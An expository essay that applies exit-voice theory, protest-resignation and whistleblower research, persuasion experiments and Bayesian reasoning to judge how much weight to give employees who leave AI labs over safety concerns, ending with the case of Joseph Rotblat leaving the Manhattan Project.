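# How People Who Leave AI Labs Affect the Credibility and Direction of AI Safety Advocacy

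## Exit, voice and loyalty: what theory says about people who leave

Since 2020, researchers and managers have left companies that build advanced AI because they thought the companies were handling its dangers badly. Some took other jobs and kept their reasons to themselves. Others gave interviews, testified to legislators, started rival companies or founded organisations that examine the work of their former employers. Their warnings attract attention because they come from insiders, who know from their jobs how an organisation builds or manages a technology. Social scientists had spent decades studying whether such warnings achieve anything in governments, businesses and religious movements before anyone resigned from an AI company over safety.

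Suppose an employee of a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, comes to believe that the lab tests its systems too little before release. She can stay and argue, leave quietly with a polite message to colleagues, or become a public leaver, someone who announces a departure and criticises the organisation, with or without disclosing new facts. If she stays, she remains in the meetings where people make decisions, but she also keeps working on the thing that worries her. If she leaves quietly, she no longer contributes to that work, but outsiders learn nothing about her concerns. If she speaks publicly, outsiders learn something, but her former colleagues may stop listening to her.

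### Hirschman's model

The economist Albert O. Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about decline in firms, organisations and states. His model starts when a product gets worse or an organisation stops doing what its members joined it to do. Dissatisfied people can respond with exit, which means leaving, or with voice, which means trying to change the organisation through complaint, argument or protest. Either can alert managers to the problem. When people exit, managers may see sales or membership fall, but they aren't told why. People who use voice explain what is wrong, but this takes effort and managers can ignore them.

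A dissatisfied member therefore weighs a fairly sure alternative against an uncertain repair. In symbols (the notation is not Hirschman's), let *G* be what membership is worth if the organisation recovers, *D* what it is worth if the decline continues, *A* the value of the best alternative elsewhere, *p* the chance that complaining brings recovery, and *c* the cost of complaining. The member stays and complains when

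*pG* + (1 − *p*)*D* − *c* > *A*

A researcher with offers from several other companies has a high *A*, so a modest fall in *p* is enough to make her go.

Members who care most about quality suffer most from an organisation's decline, so *D* falls furthest for them. They would also have complained most persistently and inventively. Where good alternatives exist, they leave early, and the organisation loses its best critics when it most needs them. Hirschman came to this idea through Nigeria's state railways, which stayed inefficient despite competition from trucks. He argued that the trucks drew away the customers who would have complained most, while public money covered the lost revenue, so railway managers felt little pressure from either complaints or losses. A lab with ample investment and many applicants looks more like that railway than like a shop that depends on each day's sales.

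Loyalty, the attachment that makes a member delay exit and try voice first, slows this drain. In the inequality, it is subtracted from *A*. A loyal member may still quarrel a good deal, since she stays to put things right. But her arguments have most force when managers believe she might leave if they ignore her. For voice to work, exit has to be possible, so that she can threaten it, but not so easy that she leaves at the first disappointment instead of arguing.

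Brown University's account of an episode in the Reagan administration shows how a credible threat to resign can work. After the White House announced lie-detector tests for all officials with access to highly classified information, Secretary of State George Shultz told reporters that he would leave on the day the government told him it did not trust him. The White House quickly backed down. Shultz was hard to replace and made his threat in public, advantages that a junior engineer making the same threat to a line manager does not have.

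Later researchers expanded Hirschman's list of responses. In 1983, Dan Farrell added neglect, in which employees stay but do the minimum. Taggart and Bedwell (2023), in *Extending Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, interviewed 12 employees of four US public lands agencies about policies they disliked, and heard of transfers to other projects, sabotage, and people working harder than their duties required. They had invited 107 people, and many who accepted said the research question resonated with them, so the interviews show that these responses exist but are weak evidence of how common they are. Transfers matter for AI labs in particular because a worried researcher who moves to another team has withdrawn from the work, but outside observers won't count a departure.

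### When leaving is no escape

Hirschman saw that many organisations continue to affect people who leave them. A customer who stops buying a bad brand of soap no longer has to deal with it, but parents who move a child from a state school to a private one still live among the people the state school educates. Public goods, such as national defence, reach everyone whether or not they contribute, and public evils, such as pollution or a reckless foreign policy, spread harm in the same way. Someone who stops helping to produce a public evil is still exposed to it. A researcher who thinks her lab may cause a catastrophe is in this position, because resigning would not protect her from it.

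Suppose an AI catastrophe would do a lab employee the same harm, *H*, wherever she works. Her departure raises its probability by *r*, because the lab loses a careful person, and her freedom to speak from outside lowers it by *s*. If *H* is large enough, salary and friendships hardly matter, and the decision depends on whether *r* or *s* is greater. Hirschman likewise argued that for public goods and evils, the real alternatives are voice from within and voice from outside, so exit becomes resignation under protest.

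Nobody can measure *r* or *s*, so people can easily deceive themselves about them. According to Hirschman, the more damage an organisation threatens to do, the more easily its members believe they must stay to prevent something worse, and this belief grows stronger the longer they stay. People who already want to leave can deceive themselves too, by overestimating how much anyone outside will listen.

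Hirschman (1974) corrected one of the book's assumptions in an article that shares its main title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. The book had treated voice as a burden, but the wave of protest after the US invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State University shootings in 1970 persuaded Hirschman that people sometimes want to take part in public action for its own sake. This gives voice an advantage over exit wherever the public interest is at stake. For example, customers switch brands when they dislike a food's taste or a car's design, but they complain about health hazards and safety problems.

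The same article gives a second reason to expect voice about safety. Sometimes producers do not yet know how to do the job well, and then they need detailed criticism, which Hirschman contrasted with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". Methods for making AI systems safe are still immature, so a safety researcher who leaves without explanation withholds the most useful thing she has, her account of what went wrong. But if protest can be rewarding in itself, her public departure is less certain to be a costly signal, an act that is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would be unlikely to do it.

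### The official dissenter

People who stay to argue risk having their objections discounted. Hirschman illustrated this with the Vietnam War, drawing on a 1968 essay by James C. Thomson Jr., a former State Department and White House official. Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its doubters and gave them a recognized role as dissenters. George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, became the in-house devil's advocate, whose colleagues invited his objections, heard them out and carried on. Johnson would greet another doubter, the aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". This arrangement let the dissenter feel that he had done his duty and his superiors feel that they had heard both sides. But when colleagues know what a dissenter will say, they can discount it in advance, and they discount it more heavily when they are sure he will not resign.

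Not every internal critic ends up this way. *The Dynamics of Employee Dissent* (Martin and Rifkin, 2004) describes Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. DeWitt did no weapons research himself, and openly criticised the managers' opposition to a comprehensive test ban. When he was attacked for this, he mobilised public figures outside the laboratory, and the managers backed down. His reputation, which the managers did not control, protected his ability to speak but did not win him the argument.

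### East Germany and the revision of 1993

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) treated exit and voice mainly as working against each other, since each person who leaves is one fewer to complain. East Germany seemed to fit this pattern for forty years. According to Bleiker's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (1993), more than two and a half million citizens had gone west by the early 1960s. After Soviet troops crushed the 1953 uprising, opposition came mostly from reform-minded communists within the elite. The Berlin Wall then closed off exit without producing much voice.

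In 1989 East Germans left and protested at the same time. Hungary opened its border with Austria on 11 September, and 15,000 East Germans reached the West within three days. In Leipzig, people had begun to gather on Mondays after a church service to call for reform. Police violently dispersed 25,000 of them on 2 October, but 70,000 came on 9 October and 120,000 a week after that. Erich Honecker, the party leader, lost power on 18 October. With some 10,000 people leaving every day, the East German government opened the borders on 9 November.

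Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, concluded that flight and protest had combined to bring down the regime. He acknowledged Leipzig sociologist Detlef Pollack's point that the events contradicted his original model insofar as it treated the two as rivals. According to Bleiker, flight contributed by leaving hospitals, factories and public transport short of staff and by forcing the leadership to admit publicly that something was wrong. It also gave staying a new meaning. Demonstrators chanted "we're staying here", and activists later told Hirschman that some had meant it as a warning that the regime would not get rid of them. However, Hirschman cites a newspaper report from early September that those who wanted to leave and those who wanted to reform the country marched separately in Leipzig.

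Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, later developed a full theory of how exit and voice affect collective action. The East German case is a poor guide to companies in one respect, because East Germans were leaving for a larger, richer and freer part of the same nation, and their state could not recruit replacements. A lab that loses five researchers can usually hire five more. Under the 1993 revision, the leavers most likely to bring about change are therefore those whose absence hurts the lab or whose departure prompts the remaining staff to organise.

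### Officials who resign in protest

*Resignation in Protest* (1975), by the political scientist Edward Weisband and the law professor Thomas Franck, studied senior officials in the United States and Britain, whose situation was much closer to a lab employee's. Americans who left over policy mostly said nothing. Time's review of the book compared them to guests who leave a bad party but are too polite to say so, and who send the President thank-you notes. Weisband and Franck thought this silence was dangerous because it let misguided policies grow into national disasters before anyone in government had made a public issue of them. JURIST's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017) concluded from their cases that anyone who hopes to work again at a high level in Washington had better not resign in protest.

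British officials behaved and fared differently. Of those who resigned in the twentieth century up to the time of the study, 53.8 per cent went public. Of these, 45.2 per cent later returned to an equivalent or higher post, compared with 41.7 per cent of those who left quietly. The gap is too small to show that protest helps a career, but the figures are good evidence that protest need not end one. Weisband and Franck attributed the British pattern largely to the Cabinet system. A British minister who resigns keeps a seat in Parliament, which provides a platform and supporters, while an American cabinet secretary has no seat in Congress. If they were right, the freedom to speak depends less on courage than on having something to fall back on, and a researcher with a university post or private wealth is better placed to speak out than one whose whole career lies within a few labs.

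The American habit of silence has since weakened. Clark (2022), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, reports more than one hundred principled resignations in the first Trump administration. For the second, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington counted 72 officials who resigned publicly over requests they believed were illegal or contrary to their oath of office, in *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*. These counts do not show whether the resignations changed any policy.

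Scholars disagree about whether to encourage resignation in protest. The political theorist Jennet Kirkpatrick told ASU Now (2018) that political exit can rally opposition inside and outside an institution and raise public awareness, citing abolitionists who resigned from office before the American Civil War. Feaver (2017) argued in *Resign in Protest?* that advocates of protest resignation by military officers understate its costs and exaggerate its benefits. In his view, officers can already give advice within the chain of command, and the country would very rarely gain from a civil–military crisis staged to advertise their disagreements. Much of this argument depends on officers' duty to elected civilians. Lab employees owe no comparable duty to their executives, so only the warning about costs and benefits applies to them.

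### Defectors, whistleblowers and apostates

People who hear a leaver's story have to decide how far to trust it. In 1998 the sociologist David Bromley, who studies new religious movements, proposed sorting leavers by how they leave and whom they associate with afterwards. A defector negotiates the departure with the organisation's authorities, and the agreed account tends to blame the defector. A whistleblower testifies to an outside regulator about specific practices, and the regulator can use that testimony against the organisation. An apostate, in Bromley's technical sense, switches loyalties completely in a highly polarised conflict and joins an opposing coalition without the organisation's consent.

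Bromley treats apostates' testimony with caution because they are under pressure to tell a certain kind of story. Their new allies regard the old organisation as wicked, so apostates have to explain why they joined it and why they changed sides. A story of deception and escape explains both, and it also relieves them of blame for what they did as members. Some listeners find such stories especially persuasive because they are conversion messages, in which speakers explain why they gave up an earlier position.

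Taken too far, this caution would let an organisation dismiss any critic who knows it from the inside, simply for being hostile to it. Researchers who reject former members' accounts also tend to rely on leaders and current members, who have their own interests. Lewis Carter, another contributor to the same debate, pointed out that former members may combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's detachment. People who leave need allies whether or not their complaints are true, so having allies is poor evidence either way. The sound course is to check particular claims against documents and other witnesses.

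Paul van Buitenen's case shows why. Van Buitenen, an auditor at the European Commission, found fraud and mismanagement there in 1998 and lost faith in the official channels for reporting it. *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* (De Maria, 2008) recounts that he sent a 34-page letter, with about 600 pages of supporting documents, to Magda Aelvoet, a leading Green politician in the European Parliament. Allying with a political party is the sort of thing Bromley's apostate does, but others could check the documents whatever van Buitenen's motives were. The whole Commission resigned in March 1999, after an inquiry by independent experts.

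Such success is unusual. Martin and Rifkin conclude that whistleblowing rarely works and usually ends in disaster for the whistleblower. They add that reprisals can also hurt the organisation, because people who doubt the complaint may still resent the treatment of the person who made it. They call this organizational jiu-jitsu. For example, public support for the car-safety campaigner Ralph Nader grew when it came out that General Motors had put him under surveillance. Outside pressure can also backfire. De Maria cites the sociologist Fabio Rojas, who studied student protests at American universities and suggested that they may have left sympathetic administrators unable to argue for the same goals from within.

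### Four outcomes

A departure can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so a fair judgement has to separate four outcomes. *Belief* is whether audiences accepted what the leaver said as true and sincere. *Use to overseers* is whether outside overseers (legislators, regulators, courts, auditors, evaluators and journalists) could act on what the leaver gave them. A famous scientist may be widely believed and still give a regulator nothing to investigate. *Internal change* is what happened in the old organisation afterwards, including any loss of people willing to object. *Division* is whether the debate split into camps that stopped listening to one another.

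The theories were built for different purposes, and some entries below are inferences from their reasoning.

| Theory | Belief | Use to overseers | Internal change | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirschman's 1970 model | No direct prediction | Low after a silent exit, higher if the leaver explains | Weaker criticism inside, unless the loss hurts or others may follow | The argument moves outside the organisation |
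| Hirschman's 1993 revision | Grows as departures become many and visible | No direct prediction | Pressure for reform, if those who stay also organise | Leavers and stayers may begin apart and then reinforce each other |
| Weisband and Franck | Little for the public to judge when officials leave silently | Higher where leavers speak and keep a platform | Policy is harder to continue unexamined | Public conflict, which they think healthier than silence |
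| Martin and Rifkin | Rises if reprisals look unjust | Depends on reaching someone able to investigate | Usually reprisals, occasionally a split among managers | Sympathy spreads, though some opponents harden |
| Bromley | High among new allies, low among loyal members | High for specific testimony, low for a general denunciation | Members reject an apostate's account | Greatest when the leaver joins an opposing coalition |

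The 1970 model and its 1993 revision differ most on how resignations change the lab itself. Under the 1970 model, a lab becomes quieter and less careful when its most worried researchers leave, but under the revision their resignations may embolden the people who remain. Evidence that could decide between the two includes whether colleagues raised more or fewer objections afterwards, whether others also resigned, and how easily managers filled the empty posts.

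## Experiments on whether audiences believe people who change sides

Bromley expected apostates' new allies to believe them readily and the members they left behind to believe them very little. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea by changing one fact about a speaker, such as a past job or a former opinion, and measuring how an audience responds. The speakers in the experiments below include an environmental campaigner, a small-town lawyer, a Republican senator and a hospital doctor, but no former employees of AI companies, so the results apply to AI labs only by analogy.

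### A convert on genetically modified crops

*Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019) is the most direct test of a conversion message. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues showed each of 727 US adults one of three edits of a video of Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer who had campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops and then defended them in a 2013 speech to farmers in Oxford.

In the 90-second advocacy version, Lynas gave only the case for GM crops. He said that they need less insecticide, they bring billions of dollars to farmers in developing countries, farmers want them enough to pirate them, and the technology is safer and more precise than conventional breeding. In a conversion version of similar length, he listed his old beliefs, called them myths and answered them with the same four claims. In a longer conversion version, of 3 minutes 15 seconds, he also explained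 how he changed his mind. He had come to see the anti-GM movement as anti-science, which conflicted with his reliance on science in the climate debate, so he went back to the research literature.

Participants then answered five questions about GM food, including whether they would eat it and whether they would support a ban on growing it. The researchers combined the answers into one attitude score. Participants also used seven-point scales to rate Lynas's credibility (including his sincerity, honesty and expertise) and the strength of each of his arguments.

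The researchers used the ratings to compare two explanations of why a conversion might persuade. It might signal sincerity, since a speaker who admits a public mistake and risks losing old friends presumably means what he says. Viewers would then find Lynas more credible and change their attitudes as a result. Alternatively, a speaker's arguments might seem better because he raises the opposing case and answers it. A mediation analysis tests such explanations by estimating how much the video changes a rating and how closely that rating is associated with the attitude, then multiplying the two estimates.

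Among the 597 people in this analysis, perceived argument strength explained the conversion videos' effect on attitudes better than Lynas's credibility did. Each conversion video raised perceived argument strength by about 0.28 points, and each point of argument strength went with a 0.53-point rise in the attitude score. The indirect effect through argument strength was therefore 0.28 × 0.53, or about 0.15 points, which is a fifth of the score's standard deviation. Ratings of Lynas's credibility rose by 0.02 points after the short conversion video and 0.13 after the long one. Neither rise was statistically significant, and the indirect effect through credibility was about 0.01 points. Viewers' beliefs about why Lynas had changed his mind did not explain the effect either, and the long account of his reasoning was no more persuasive than the short one.

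*Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, a summary from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which ran the study, concludes that the conversion story influenced attitudes more than direct advocacy did. That conclusion is based on the indirect effect, because the paper does not test the total difference in attitudes between the videos. Adding the paper's coefficients gives total effects of roughly 0.08 for the short conversion video and 0.13 for the long one, so the overall advantage was small and may not be distinguishable from zero.

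The mediation result also has weaknesses. Participants reported their attitudes before they rated the arguments, and one rating asked whether an argument "helped me feel confident about GM crops", which is close to asking about their attitudes again. In the comparison group, who saw the advocacy version, 54 per cent also believed that Lynas had changed his mind. The credibility estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of about a third of a point after the long video. The experiment is good evidence that a conversion story need not make a speaker seem much more honest, but weaker evidence about how it does affect audiences.

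Older experiments cited by Lyons and colleagues did find a gain in credibility. In Dutton (1973), audiences trusted "maverick" speakers who had abandoned a comfortable position more than speakers who delivered their organisation's line. Audiences also changed their opinions more after hearing the mavericks. In Levine and Valle (1975), participants preferred a reformed alcoholic to a lifelong teetotaller as a speaker against drinking. Dutton's mavericks had given up a career, so they are more like a resigning researcher than Lynas is.

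Lynas also moved towards the scientific consensus, and fewer than one in five participants considered the subject very or extremely important. A researcher who leaves an AI lab usually moves from building a technology to warning about it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that a shift from support to opposition might affect audiences differently.

### Speaking against one's own side

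Audiences consider whether something other than the truth of a claim led the speaker to make it. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes an experiment on this that she ran with Eagly and Chaiken. Participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of major changes to the company's waste disposal, despite the financial risk to the company. Some participants learned that the lawyer had past ties to industry, and others that he had past ties to environmental interests. The experimenters also varied whether he spoke to company workers or to environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

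When the lawyer had an environmental background, participants thought he was sincere but believed his past had distorted his view of the facts. Wood calls this a knowledge bias. When he told an environmentalist audience what it wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere and suspected him of slanting the facts, which she calls a reporting bias. He persuaded more people when his speech went against his past or his audience, because the state of the river was then their best explanation for what he said.

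A lab researcher who criticises her employer should have this advantage at first, because her salary and friendships give her reasons to defend the lab. But the advantage depends on what listeners expect her to say, and once she works for an advocacy group, they expect warnings. If she was already known for worrying about AI catastrophe when she joined the lab, listeners may also learn little from hearing that she still does. Wood also predicted that surprise would stop helping when a message was very far from the listeners' own opinions, because they would refuse to believe that the facts could have led anyone to it. A former lab employee who predicts human extinction may have this problem with people who find the idea absurd.

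Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested whether speakers who contradict their own side can dispel political rumours. Opponents of the 2010 US health care law had spread a false rumour that it would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. In May 2010, Berinsky assigned 1,596 people to five groups. One group read nothing, and the other four read a news story containing the rumour. The first of these four saw only the rumour, the second also saw a correction from medical and retirees' organisations, and the last two saw that correction plus a statement from either a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman. Republicans opposed the law, so the senator was the speaker who contradicted their own side.

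Fifty-eight per cent of those who read the Republican's correction rejected the rumour, compared with 50 per cent of those who read nothing. But the three corrections were about equally effective in the full sample. The Republican's stood out only among the 876 people who passed two attention checks, and even among them its lead over the Democrat's was not statistically significant. The two politicians also used different words, which could account for some of the gap.

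About a week later, Berinsky questioned 699 of the careful readers again. The share who rejected the rumour had fallen by about ten percentage points among those who had read the Republican's correction, and the groups no longer differed reliably. In a second study that autumn, with 1,000 people, the benefit of a correction again shrank within a month. Berinsky suspects that corrections wear off partly because repeating the rumour makes it familiar. A lab's critic who gains an audience through one surprising interview would probably have a similarly modest effect, which may fade before a legislature can act.

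### Criticism from members and outsiders

The Republican senator contradicted his own side without leaving his party, but a former employee has left, and her old colleagues may no longer think of her as one of them. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey found that groups accept criticism from members much more readily than the same criticism from outsiders, a pattern known as the intergroup sensitivity effect. In his experiments, Australians were less defensive when a fellow Australian criticised Australia. The University of Queensland paper *It's ok if we say it no one else can* (2004) reported that foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness as foreigners who had never been there. The difference between Australian and foreign critics depended on whether listeners thought the critic meant to be constructive, and hardly at all on how much experience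 they thought the critic had.

FORRT's *Beyond motivated reasoning*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Thürmer and McCrea (2021) judged the classic studies largely too small and found the effect again in a larger study with a plan registered in advance. The effect was even stronger among bystanders, who did not belong to the criticized group. Liang (2021), in *Intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*, also found it among 452 people who read about a company merger, so it is not confined to nations and religions.

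Belonging to a group only partly protects its critics from backlash. In two American experiments, with 637 and 647 participants, people reacted more negatively to attacks on their own party from an opponent than from a fellow member. But they also disliked a fellow member who attacked their party more than they disliked an opponent who attacked the opposing party. Psychologists call this harsher judgement of one's own dissenters the black sheep effect.

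In Hornsey's terms, a former lab employee is like the foreigner who has lived in Australia: she has plenty of experience with the group but isn't a member. If her former colleagues think she has changed sides, her years at the lab will do little to soften their response. The public may still see her as an insider, especially when headlines give her old job title, and so may find her criticism surprising. Her resignation could therefore make the public more likely to believe her while reducing her influence within the lab.

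These experiments compared members with outsiders and did not include people who had left, so any conclusion about leavers is a prediction. If the findings do apply to them, colleagues will take an employee's objection better in an internal memo than in a newspaper interview after she has left. She can still keep some influence if they remain convinced that she wants the lab to do better, but that will be harder if she joins a campaign to close it.

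### Complicity, accusation and motive

Most people who leave a lab over safety helped to build the systems they now criticise. Richardson and Garner (2019) tested how such involvement affects whistleblowers' reputations among university alumni and among members of fraternities and sororities. *Constructing the Heroic Whistleblower* (Richardson and McGlynn, 2021) reports that both groups rated whistleblowers who had taken part in the wrongdoing as less likeable and less credible than those who had only witnessed it. Fraternity and sorority members also rated whistleblowers with altruistic motives higher than those with selfish ones. According to the University of North Texas, where Richardson works, the researchers argue that whistleblowers who win this kind of support are more likely to succeed.

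This puts the best-informed critics at a disadvantage. The engineer who trained a model knows more about its faults than an employee in another department, but she also bears more responsibility for them. A loss of sympathy might matter a great deal to a campaign, but an overseer who wants facts should accept it.

Accusing someone of wrongdoing can make the accuser look more trustworthy. In *Building Trust by Tearing Others Down*, Kennedy and Schweitzer treat an accusation as a signal of integrity because the accuser risks retaliation and a damaged reputation. In their first experiment, 592 people read about business presentations in which one speaker proposed selling a harmful glue in countries with weaker environmental rules. Another speaker either called the proposal unethical or said nothing. Participants' trust in the accuser averaged 5.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.26 for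 the silent speaker and 5.35 for a speaker who said that selling the glue abroad would be unethical but accused no one.

In the second experiment, students worked on number puzzles in groups that included two actors, one of whom cheated by exaggerating everyone's score so that the whole group received more money. None of the real participants objected. In half the sessions, the other actor told the cheat that the figures were too high and that this was "pretty unethical", which threatened the group's bonus. Later, each participant could entrust up to $3 to the two actors, knowing that the experimenter would double whatever they handed over and that the recipient could choose how much to return. The 99 participants in the analysis entrusted an average of $1.51 to the other actor when he had objected, compared with $1.19 when he had kept quiet.

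A third experiment, with 191 participants, included an accuser who had earlier suggested exploiting a legal loophole despite the environmental damage. Accusing someone else neither raised nor lowered trust in him. The difference between ethical and hypocritical accusers fell just short of statistical significance. The hypocritical accuser never admitted a fault, so it remains unclear how people would treat someone who leaves an AI lab and begins by describing their own part in the problem.

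In Kennedy and Schweitzer's fourth experiment, the 568 participants trusted an accuser more than someone who had no comment (4.54 points versus 4.14), before they could tell whether the accusation was true. This matters to overseers because an audience may also put more trust in someone who leaves a lab and publicly accuses it, before anyone has checked the accusation.

Where a critic takes a complaint also affects what people think of the critic's character. In an experiment published in 2025, German and Dutch psychologists asked 742 adults to imagine being hospital doctors whose teammate had overbilled an insurer. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, discovered this and responded in one of four ways. Participants rated Bauer's moral character on a six-point scale.

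| What Dr Bauer did | Average rating of moral character |
|---|---|
| Kept quiet | 2.64 |
| Told the hospital's compliance department | 4.07 |
| Told the authorities | 3.87 |
| Told a national newspaper | 2.83 |

Participants thought better of Bauer when they believed the doctor wanted to do the right thing or help others, and worse when they suspected the doctor wanted to cause harm. Suspecting that Bauer wanted a personal advantage made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other motives. These beliefs explained part of the gap between the newspaper and the other channels. But the researchers measured the beliefs without varying them, so the direction of cause is uncertain. People may first decide that someone is good and then assume good motives.

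Bauer went straight to the newspaper, whereas many real whistleblowers go public only after managers ignore them. Participants also judged Bauer while imagining themselves as colleagues, who may resent publicity more than a newspaper's readers would. Still, Richardson and McGlynn cite two other studies in which public support fell as whistleblowers moved from internal to outside channels. A lab employee who can show that she complained internally first can answer the suspicion that she wanted to do damage. Telling a regulator hurt Bauer's reputation only slightly more than telling the compliance department did, and a regulator can investigate.

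### What a costly exit proves

These experiments measure what audiences believe, and probability theory can help work out what they should believe. Suppose that a sincere employee would resign in a particular way with probability *a*, and an insincere one with probability *b*. A resignation of that kind multiplies the odds that she is sincere by *a*/*b*. A large sacrifice strengthens the evidence only if it deters insincere people more than sincere ones, so that *b* falls by a larger proportion than *a*.

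Giving up money often makes it harder to believe that someone left a lab for profit. Coxon, for example, forfeited equity when she resigned from an AI company in 2026. But the same sum is a smaller sacrifice for someone who is already rich, or who expects to earn more from a new company, a book or a speaking career. Someone the lab was about to dismiss may have given up almost nothing.

A sincere warning can still be wrong. In the experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, participants thought the environmentalist lawyer meant what he said but doubted his grasp of the facts. A researcher may give up a fortune because of a mistaken forecast. Her sacrifice is good evidence of what she believes, but it is evidence about the lab only to the extent that people in her position tend to be right.

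### One resignation among thousands

Observers also have to consider how many people could have resigned. A large lab employs thousands, and even if it is well run, a few of them will probably conclude that it is dangerous. Journalists hear mainly from those who leave angrily, so the public hears from a small group that differs systematically from the staff as a whole.

The following example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a lab's work poses a serious danger. Each employee will resign in protest with probability 0.4 per cent if the danger is serious and 0.1 per cent if it is not, independently of the others. Before anything happens, the observer picks one employee by name, and that employee then resigns. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of serious danger is

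(0.3 × 0.004) / (0.3 × 0.004 + 0.7 × 0.001) ≈ 63%

Now suppose the observer doesn't pick an employee in advance and hears only that at least one of 3,000 has resigned in protest. If the danger is serious, the chance of this is 1 − 0.996³⁰⁰⁰, which is almost exactly 1. If it is not, the chance is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.95. Because the news was very likely in either case, the observer's probability that the danger is serious rises only from 30 to about 31 per cent.

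The total number of resignations is much more informative. The observer should expect about twelve if the danger is serious and about three if it is not. When exactly *k* people resign, the odds of serious danger are multiplied by

(0.004 / 0.001)ᵏ × (0.996 / 0.999)³⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Each person who leaves multiplies the odds by four, while each person who stays multiplies them by about 0.997. One person staying hardly changes the odds, but nearly 3,000 people staying reduces them by a factor of about 8,000.

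| What the observer learns | Probability of serious danger |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| One person named in advance resigned | 63% |
| At least one of ten people named in advance resigned | 63% |
| At least one of 3,000 people resigned | 31% |
| Exactly 3 of 3,000 resigned | 0.3% |
| Exactly 7 of 3,000 resigned | 46% |
| Exactly 8 of 3,000 resigned | 78% |
| Exactly 12 of 3,000 resigned | 99.9% |

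A resignation from a small group that outsiders were already watching, such as a ten-person safety team, keeps nearly all its value as evidence. A dramatic resignation that journalists pick out afterward from anywhere in the company is much weaker evidence.

The steep rise from seven resignations to twelve depends on employees deciding independently. Real colleagues do not, because they share managers, friends and rumours, and may wait for the same date to sell shares. If one admired researcher persuades eleven others to follow her, the twelve departures may provide little more evidence than hers alone. Outsiders may also undercount protest resignations, because a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a former employee to criticise the company, can make a protest look like an ordinary change of job. An observer who sees only three of twelve protest resignations would then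 be very confident in the wrong conclusion.

Giving specific reasons for leaving helps with both problems. A researcher who says she has lost confidence in the lab's leadership could be describing negligence or a personal quarrel. If she says that the lab released a model before finishing a required safety test, an auditor can look for the test records. If the records confirm her account, it no longer matters how many colleagues might have resigned.

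Employees who stay can provide evidence that resignations do not. In the invented example, suppose that 40 per cent of staff would privately call the danger serious if it were serious, and 10 per cent would if it were not. If an evaluator questions 20 randomly chosen employees and eight call the danger serious, the probability that it is serious rises from 30 per cent to more than 99 per cent. If only two do, the probability falls below 1 per cent. The survey must be anonymous, because current staff have jobs and equity to protect. It should also include people who left recently, since Hirschman's model predicts that the most worried employees will already have gone.

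## Two scientists who left weapons programmes: Joseph Rotblat and David Parnas

In December 1944 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project without telling his colleagues why. He did not publish his reasons for forty years and gained influence by other means. In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US missile-defence programme and sent eight essays with his letter. He published his reasons within months, so other computer scientists could test them.

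### Why Rotblat left Los Alamos

Rotblat moved from Warsaw to Liverpool in 1939 to work under the physicist James Chadwick. He suspected that a uranium bomb was possible, feared that Germany would build one, and gradually persuaded himself that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using his. Early in 1944 he joined Chadwick's British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb.

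Rotblat explained his departure in a 1985 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, part of which a US nuclear museum has put online as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was lodging. Groves said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about the danger of a nuclear arms race between East and West. Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave.

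When Chadwick passed on the request, the laboratory's intelligence chief showed him a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been visiting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against security rules. The agents had attached dates to conversations they had invented, so Rotblat could easily refute them, and the intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless. He still ordered Rotblat not to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. On the journey home, a box of his notes and letters disappeared from a train, and he never got it back. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the spying accusation also kept him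 out of the United States until 1964.

Other scientists at Los Alamos had joined because they feared a German bomb, and Rotblat asked some of them, before and long after he left, why they stayed. Most often, they said they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat had to hide his reasons for leaving, so none of them had to answer his argument at the time. His departure was a silent exit in Hirschman's sense and had no visible effect on the project.

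### Doubts about the simple story

In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin that he had not wanted to talk about this part of his life until the *Bulletin*'s editors asked him to, so the security order does not explain his forty years of silence. One of the editors, John Holdren, would agree to a favour only if Rotblat wrote the article. Holdren (2005) later described Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, in *Retrospective*, an obituary for the journal *Science*.

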